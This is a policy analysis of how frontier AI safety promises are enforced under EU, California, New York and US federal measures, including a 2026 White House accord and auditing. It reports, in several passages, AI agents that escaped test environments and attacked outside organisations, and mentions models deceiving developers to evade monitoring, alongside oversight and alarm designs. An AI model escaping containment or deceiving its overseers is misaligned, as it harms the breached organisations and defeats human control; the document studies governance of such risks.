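### Enforcement and the first cases

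The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into line. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict or recall them, and fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

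The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules concerns OpenAI and Anthropic agents that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October that the Commission had asked both companies for more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations in the EU.

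On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither company had been charged with a breach.

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers quoted in the autumn doubted that the Act covered them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

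Both companies signed the code, which gives the Commission some support because officials can compare the companies' promises with their actions. In its safety chapter, they promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. They also promised to isolate models to prevent them from copying themselves out, and to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

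The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but not for breaking the code alone. If the exemption covers the tests, OpenAI and Anthropic may have broken their commitments under the code without breaching the Act. The Commission would have a stronger case if the escaped models were versions of products already on sale, or if the incidents revealed dangers that the companies should have covered in their reports on such products. It could also settle for binding commitments on how the two companies contain their agents, and so avoid asking a court how far the exemption extends.

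## Writing the promises into statute: California, New York and the federal dispute

In the European Union, a company that violates its own safety framework also violates the code, but the Commission can fine it only for breaching the AI Act. The California and New York statutes are more direct, making it unlawful for a large developer to violate the framework it has published. California adopted this rule after its governor vetoed a far more demanding bill.

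### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had four main duties:

- Before training, they had to secure the model against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol.
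- Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure with mass casualties or $500 million in damage.
- They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or put it to use inside the company.
- They had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

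The framework had to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to easily tell whether the company was following it. The Seoul text sets a similar standard only for thresholds.

If a violation harmed someone or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages or ask a court to stop a release. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would consider the quality of its framework, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' frameworks. A developer that had followed a poor framework could therefore still lose.

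### Anthropic's letter and the amendments

Anthropic had publicised its own framework more than any other company, but it did not support the bill as first drafted. In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) agreed that developers should have frameworks and be honest about them, but objected to officials judging the contents before any harm had occurred. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own policy, yet the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic thought a new state agency would do no better and might entrench bad practices.

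Anthropic proposed that each company write its own framework, and that the state mainly check that companies published their frameworks, followed them and told the truth about them. If a framework fell short of best practice and this contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic called this shared liability the core of its proposal.

Legislators accepted some of these requests in August. They also softened the standard of care from "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe to "reasonable care", and removed criminal penalties for lying to the state. The table shows what happened to six of Anthropic's requests in SB 1047 and in SB 53, the law California enacted a year later.

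| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Little enforcement before harm occurs | narrower, but a court could still block a release | penalties for non-publication, false statements and breaking one's own framework |
| Liability after a catastrophe that depends on the quality of the framework | included | absent |
| No new state agency | original agency removed, but a nine-member board added | no new agency; an existing emergency office receives reports |
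| 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| No identity checks on large cloud customers | checks kept | absent |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | contractors included | employees with safety duties only |

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. The company believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but was not certain.

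### The opposition and the veto

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill the same day in a letter to Wiener, arguing that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, and that companies might leave California. It cited Biden's executive order and the White House commitments as evidence that the federal government was already acting. Trump revoked the order five months later. Wiener had warned of this during the debate because the Republican platform promised repeal.

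Google claimed that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta complained that it would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and place unrealistic obligations on open-source providers, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

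Meta's objection about open models had merit. The bill required a developer to take reasonable care over modified copies of its model, unless someone else had used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to modify it, but a company that publishes its weights can't supervise what people do with them. Meta's objection that standards were missing was weaker, because the company had agreed at Seoul in May to set its own thresholds and explain them.

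The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, not by how people used them. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that a state might have to act if Congress did not.

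Newsom's objection to size thresholds probably mattered less than his veto message suggests. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. But SB 53 requires much less of the companies above the threshold, so a badly chosen threshold does less harm.

### The expert report

Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to advise him on what to do instead. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, was one of the draft's reviewers.

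Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any bill. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, under which developers would publish more about their safety practices and pre-release tests, because the industry had not settled on what to disclose. The state would protect whistleblowers, collect reports of harmful incidents, and give outside evaluators legal protection (a "safe harbour") when they test a company's models in good faith. They also recommended that thresholds follow from the purpose of each rule, and that officials be able to replace the metric as well as update the number.

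Wiener rewrote SB 53 to carry out these recommendations, but the enacted law kept more of the "trust" half than the "verify" half. It has no safe harbour for evaluators, and legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of the audit requirement among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and let companies keep their risk assessments of internal models out of public view.

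Two industry groups still opposed the bill in September, and three more, including the state chamber of commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic endorsed it, though it would have preferred a federal law. It favored the bill's disclosure rules over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

### What SB 53 requires

A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. As in the EU, the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue the year before. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides the duties as follows.

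| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | not required | write it, publish it and comply with it |
| Transparency report at each release | basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the part played by outside evaluators |
| Report of a critical safety incident | within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | the same |
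| Summary of risks from internal use | not required | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Whistleblowers | no retaliation or gagging contracts | also an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | none | up to $1 million per violation |

The last row contains a gap. A smaller frontier developer must report an incident, but the clause on civil penalties mentions only large ones.

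The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its weights, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks of models it uses only internally. The law does not set the thresholds. The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

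The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is therefore doubtful whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to report the agents that broke into other organisations' systems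 in the summer of 2026. The EU code gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is injured.

The whistleblower protection covers employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The list of protected disclosures does not include reports to journalists. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a heavy burden, that it would have acted the same way anyway.

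In a 2024 CalMatters article that The Markup carried, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that Microsoft had given an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India in 2022 without approval. He thought SB 1047 would have prevented the release or led an employee to report it promptly. Under SB 53, a safety employee could report such a release if the company's framework required approval. If the framework did not mention it, the employee would have to show a catastrophic danger, which a 2022 chatbot hardly posed.

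### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still amending its bill. AI companies lobbied over the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to California's law. They passed the amendments, and Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

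| | As passed, June 2025 | Final version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | no release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | no such ban; the company follows its published framework |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
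| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcement | attorney general | attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the 72-hour rule and the original penalties, which equal SB 1047's percentages applied to a $100 million model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut both penalties by 90 percent. The new revenue test also changes which companies fall under the main duties. A start-up that spent $150 million training a model but earned $50 million would have been fully covered in June 2025 but is now exempt from most of the duties. An established company with $5 billion in revenue and a model that cost unusually little to train is now covered,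 though it would not have been under the June 2025 version.

New York's new office can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions, which the legislature must then pass. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and if regulators discover a loophole that year, the state may be able to close it within months.

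### When a company breaks its own framework

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has promised in a published framework that outside biologists will test every new frontier model for two weeks before release. In March 2027 a rival announces a launch. The developer releases its own model after four days of internal tests and states in its transparency report that it followed the framework. A member of its safety team knows this is false.

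Under the Seoul commitments, the company has broken its promise, but no official is responsible for deciding whether it complied. If the breach becomes public, the company risks bad publicity and perhaps a deception case. It can also announce that its approach has evolved.

Under SB 53, the same conduct involves at least two violations, because the company failed to comply with its framework and made a false statement about complying. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for each. The act's good-faith exemption could cover the statement if the person who wrote it reasonably believed it, but it does not cover the skipped test. The employee can report both violations and is protected from retaliation. The act does not let the attorney general have the model withdrawn, which SB 1047 would have allowed through the courts.

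New York could also penalise the company. If a court treated the false statement as a subsequent violation, the maximum there would be $4 million ($1 million plus $3 million). The two states together could then collect $6 million, or 0.3% of the company's revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%, or $60 million. A company in a close race may accept a $6 million fine to launch ten days earlier, so the lawsuit, the evidence it would make public and the protected employee are probably stronger deterrents than the fine.

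A careful company could avoid the violation by changing the framework first. Its executives could replace the two-week test with "appropriate expert review" on 1 March, release the model on 5 March, and publish the new framework with a paragraph of reasons on 31 March. On a literal reading, this is lawful in California because the 30-day deadline for publishing a change runs from the date of the change. Until 31 March, the public would be reading a promise that the company had already dropped. If the company had not made the change before the release, the attorney general would need its internal records to prove that. A drafter could remove this problem with one clause stating that a weaker framework takes effect only once the company has published it and does not apply to a model already in testing.

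### The federal attempts to override state law

The companies' preference for a single federal law had support in Congress, although Congress had not written one. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a version of the ban from the bill. If the ban had become law, SB 53 might have been unenforceable from the start.

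Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. IAPP reports that the order relies mainly on Justice Department lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law on Heels of White House Executive*).

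A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so a court would have to find the state law invalid. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists three possible arguments: that a state law interferes with commerce between states, that federal regulation overrides it, or that it violates the First Amendment.

The second argument is weak as long as there is no federal statute on frontier models for the state laws to conflict with, and Trump's voluntary scheme of June 2026 does little to change that. The First Amendment argument is more serious. SB 53 compels companies to publish their views on how dangerous their products are, and Maryland lost its law on political advertisements because it compelled speech. California can answer that SB 53 lets companies choose their own procedures and requires them to describe those procedures.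 On the commerce argument, both laws apply to companies based elsewhere, but a developer can comply with both using nearly the same documents, so it is harder to show that the states impose conflicting burdens.

Both states also prepared for a federal law. California's emergency office can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes a similar power in New York. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law or the terms of a federal contract.

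The December order did not stop New York from completing its law three months later. In mid-2026, lawyers were still advising companies to prepare for January 2027. Congress has not enacted a federal standard for frontier models, but it could override both states' laws.

Britain has no frontier AI statute to override. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Anthropic voluntarily gave the UK institute access to Mythos in April 2026.

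### Whether the laws only codify existing practice

In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener described SB 1047 as codifying "commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". The description fits SB 53 even better, because its legislative findings call safety frameworks an industry best practice that the major developers had already established. A sceptic can fairly ask what the public gains when a state requires Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to publish documents already on their websites.

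Supporters give two answers. One is that the industry includes more than the leading firms. Anthropic told Newsom in 2024 that some companies still had no framework, that others had been vague about theirs, and that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its tests. A statute applies even to companies that decline to sign a pledge or a code. Meta refused to sign the EU code, but it must publish a framework in California once it trains a model above the threshold.

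The other answer, which Wiener gave in hearings, is that "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years", or what pressure for profit they will face. Under SB 53 a new chief executive can't quietly delete the framework or ignore it.

The law is much less effective when a company openly weakens its commitments. In February 2026, nearly two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It published the new policy and its reasons the same day, which is all the statute requires of a company changing its framework. The EU code partly addresses this problem by requiring frameworks to remain "state-of-the-art", but California has no such minimum standard.

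Anthropic had warned in its August 2024 letter that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It wanted stronger incentives as well, such as liability. SB 53 requires transparency but adds no liability beyond what a victim could claim under ordinary law.

Holding companies to their own promises may reward vague ones. A company that promises a two-week test by outside biologists can be fined for stopping after four days, but it is almost impossible to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate" testing. SB 1047 addressed this by requiring frameworks that a third party could check, which would have been a small burden for careful companies. Legislators could restore that requirement without reviving the rest of the vetoed bill. In New York, the new office could try to impose it by rule, if the courts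 accept that its powers extend that far.

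## Checking whether the promises were kept

Vague promises are hard to check and to enforce. No official had the job of checking whether companies kept the White House commitments of 2023, so Wang and three colleagues tried to do it from public documents. They scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions, and the average score was 53%. Readers could easily take that average to mean that companies complied more, or less, than it actually shows.

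### How the 16 companies scored

The researchers took each question, or indicator, from the wording of the commitments. A company earned a point if its own documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers read blog posts, technical reports and company policies, and used an AI search tool to find pages they had missed. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked only at the company's flagship model.

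OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 4 points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before. The table adds up the points for each commitment.

| Commitment | Indicators | Points awarded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI content | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92% |
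| Public reporting | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| Societal risks | 4 | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 34 of 64 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Outside reports of flaws | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Model weights | 3 | 11 of 48 | 23% |
| All eight | 30 | 256 of 480 | 53% |

For model weights, the study's summary gives a lower average, 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The study scored 16 companies on three indicators (secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it), so 17% means eight points out of 48. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and Amazon and Google one each. The table also gives three points to Palantir, a data-analysis company, by default because, to the researchers' knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. The summary's figures match the table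 only if Palantir is counted as a zero. With its default points, the average is 23% and ten companies are at zero. It seems fairest to leave Palantir out, which gives eight points out of 45, or 18%. Model weights have the lowest average on any of these counts.

Default points also explain much of the high score for marking AI content. Eight companies had no flagship model that produced audio or images, but each received all four points anyway. Together with Palantir's three points, that makes 35 points for promises that did not apply. Leaving those cases out would change the overall average only slightly, to 221 out of 445, or 50%, but Palantir's score would fall from 47% to 30%.

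### Silence and failure

Public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments in which companies promised to publish anything, so a zero on any of the other seven may mean only that the company did not disclose what it had done. A company that secures its model weights well but never says so gets the same zero as one that leaves them unsecured. Adobe, for example, tests its image model Firefly with an internal red team, but it received no point because it had not made clear which risks the team covered.

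Keeping some security details private is also sensible, but at least one developer met each of the three indicators on model weights without revealing anything dangerous. Anthropic's policy, for instance, mentions an insider risk programme but does not explain how it works. Wang and colleagues conclude that other companies could disclose more without weakening their security.

A zero for public reporting is more serious, because not publishing is itself the failure. Only five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for publishing safety evaluations. Nvidia had published some, but none on chemical, biological or nuclear risks. Some of the 16 companies might still have a defence if they never released a model powerful enough for the commitments to cover.

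### Whether the pledge changed anything

High scores are also ambiguous. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. All 16 also earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards by joining a consortium run by the US institute.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think the July signers probably scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better, rather than because earlier and closer involvement made them more careful. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through the August 2024 testing agreements that a new government body negotiated with them a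 year after the pledge.

To measure the effect of the pledge, someone would have had to score the same companies in June 2023, along with similar companies that never signed. If the signatories had risen from 40% to 53% and the others from 30% to 43%, both groups would have gained 13 points, and the pledge would have had no visible effect. Nobody collected these scores. The researchers propose an easier substitute, in which each company publishes a report six months after signing that lists what it did under each commitment and makes clear what it would not otherwise have done. The company would be judging its own motives, but outsiders could at least compare its account with the dates of its earlier policies.

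### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because a signatory has either published a safety framework or it hasn't. METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, keeps a list of companies that have, and in March 2025, a month after the deadline, it included twelve. Ten were among the 16 companies that signed in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later. Eight of the 20 signatories were not on the list, including IBM, Mistral, Samsung and all three Chinese companies.

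The deadline evidently mattered, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their safety frameworks in the week or so before the Paris summit. METR still counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, so those that missed the deadline seem to have felt little pressure to catch up after the summit.

Counting documents also gives a weak one the same weight as a strong one. xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models, and promised a revised version within three months. The final version came out in August 2025, about three months late.

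SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The criteria were taken from risk management in industries where accidents kill people, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises itself to do so. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A framework that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, 17 points more than the leading company. The remaining 48 points were for practices that no company had fully adopted.

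According to SaferAI, almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, searched systematically for unknown risks, or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. The last gap is directly relevant to the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot control. The other two are mostly failures to meet SaferAI's standards, which are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score does not show that a company broke its promise.

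Wang's team gave OpenAI 83% on the White House commitments, but SaferAI gave it 33% in ratings published in July 2025. The scores differ because Wang's team looked for public evidence that OpenAI had done what it promised in 2023, while SaferAI compared the company's framework with good practice in other dangerous industries. A company can score well on the first measure by keeping undemanding promises. Neither study tested whether staff followed the documents, and both can go out of date quickly. For example, Anthropic led SaferAI's 2025 ratings with a policy that included a promise to pause, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

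### Google and the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It announced that the model beat rivals by meaningful margins on common benchmarks. Google called the release experimental, but within days it had opened the model to users of its free app.

In early April, Tulsee Doshi, a Google product executive, told TechCrunch that the company had held the report back because the release was experimental. Doshi said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the report when the model became generally available. About three weeks after the release, Google published a short model card, a document that summarises a model's abilities, limits and test results. Outside experts complained that it contained few details and did not mention Google's safety framework. In late April, more than a month after the public began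 using the model, Google released a fuller version with results from tests for dangerous capabilities.

In August, a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and of setting a dangerous precedent. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set dates for its safety reports, and to disclose who outside the company tested each model and when. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks by the UK institute and others. The institute had received the model in question only after its release.

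Google has a reasonable defence based on the wording of the commitments. The Seoul text requires a company to assess risks before it deploys a model and to be open about how it carries out its promises. The White House list commits companies to publishing a report on each significant new release in scope. Neither sets a date for publication. If Google had finished its tests before 25 March, as it said, it could argue that it was merely slow to publish.

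The defence is weaker when judged against the purpose of the promises. People use a safety report to decide whether to rely on a model, and researchers use it to look for dangers the company missed. During the first month they could do neither. The word "experimental" described Google's plans for the product, not how much harm the model could do. If every developer used the same label, nobody would owe a report until a model was in wide use. The drafters could have prevented the dispute by requiring the report by the day anyone outside the company and its testers can use the model. California's SB 53 and the EU code both now tie a report to the release.

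### Self-reports, outside scores and government tests

| Method | What the checker sees | Who chooses the checker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | everything, but the company selects what to publish | nobody outside the company | no one verifies the answers |
| Outside scoring | published documents | the researchers themselves | cannot tell silence from failure |
| Government testing | the model, sometimes without safeguards | the government | results often stay secret |
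| Paid auditor | internal records and staff, if the contract allows | usually the company | the auditor depends on its client for income |

The G7 code of conduct has the most developed system of self-reporting. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a common reporting form for companies that follow the code. The form covers seven areas, including risk evaluation, security, incident management and the marking of AI content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

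The form partly solves the problem of silence. A researcher can only guess why a company has never mentioned insider threats, but can see when it skips or dodges a direct question. The common questions also make companies easier to compare. But the OECD does not audit the answers, and companies tend to judge themselves generously. Salesforce, for example, claimed that its bug bounty met the White House commitment on outside reports of flaws, although it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta claimed to have shared safety information by publishing material that anyone could read. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims, which they could do only because the companies had made them in public.

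A government tester can discover that a model does something its developer denies or doesn't know about. It is less able to check promises about staff, money or board oversight, because testing a model doesn't reveal whether they were kept. Its conclusions are also less useful to the public if the standard behind them is secret. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026) asked Trump to publish the confidential framework that American officials now use to review frontier models.

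The tester must also be free to report unwelcome findings. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US institute, which the administration has renamed again, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the White House had staked its reputation on its own agreement with the largest developers, so a finding that one of them was unsafe would embarrass the officials who received it.

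### Paid auditors and the 2026 White House accord

That agreement relies on auditors whom the companies hire. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, were not among them. The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

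1. Staff monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
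4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

One example is the escape of agents from test environments in the summer of 2026. Under the accord, engineers should have a monitor that raises an alarm when an agent reaches the internet. The internal team might stage a fake escape to see whether the alarm sounds. The auditor might repeat the test without warning and read the records of earlier alarms. If an alarm had sounded in June and nobody had responded, the auditor should tell the board committee, even if the engineers kept quiet. These layers of checking help only if the people in each are independent enough to contradict the others.

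Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). When asked about bad actors, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. He did not name the FTC, which could treat a broken promise as deception. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord as telling the companies to police themselves.

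The accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then agreed to do.

| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| its own staff team watching over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| a contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
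| a public plan, with dates, for building technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| minimum standards that those safeguards must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| a first compliance review by independent directors (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

These dates improve on the 2023 list. By early January, journalists can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, and which one, and a refusal to answer will be newsworthy. But the companies have no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, adopt its minimum standards on 31 January and hold its board meeting the same day. The committee would then review compliance before the auditor had tested anything, and the auditor would have spent its first month without a standard to test against. A third deadline, for a first audit report in the summer of 2027, would fix this.

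Other wording is also noncommittal or vague. The White House said the companies "will aim" to carry out the measures (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The controls are supposed to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", which nobody has defined. Officials and companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body. If a company misses a date, the task force can complain, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

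### Who audits the auditor

The accord does not specify who is qualified to audit a frontier model or what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or agree to a scope so narrow that it misses the main risks. A customer who reads only the favourable conclusion would not know about either problem. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the accord's terms plainly leave auditors' qualifications and independence undefined.

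Letting the company choose its auditor makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer receives two offers. One auditor asks for twelve weeks, a version of the model without safeguards and the right to interview staff. The other asks for two weeks and a folder of documents, and charges a tenth of the price. Both would satisfy the accord, and a company in a hurry has good reason to take the second. Over time the careful auditor loses business or lowers its standards. A second commentary from the audit industry, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), makes this point about undercutting and calls for rules on auditors.

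Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, and the United States dealt with it by law. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 with accounts that its auditor had approved, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and barred those auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Companies still pay their auditors, but auditors now have a reason not to be lenient. The accord has no equivalent, but companies could start on one without a new law. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have already accepted the EU code's test of independence for outside evaluators, and they could apply it to the auditors they hire under the accord.

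Desai proposes minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of business ties before the work begins, outside review of the auditors' quality, and reports that state what the auditor left out. These proposals are sensible, but they let the company choose its auditor. A stronger rule would let the board committee choose, or have an outside body assign an auditor from an approved list.

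Any list of approved auditors would cause disputes over who belongs on it. The people who know most about testing frontier models work at a few small organisations. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. An evaluator with strong views about catastrophe may be tempted to exaggerate a danger, and one that wants repeat business may be tempted to play it down. Accounting firms have fewer such ties but know less about how models fail. Desai suggests that an audit needs both technical evaluators and people trained in checking controls, which would also make it harder for either group's bias to decide the result.

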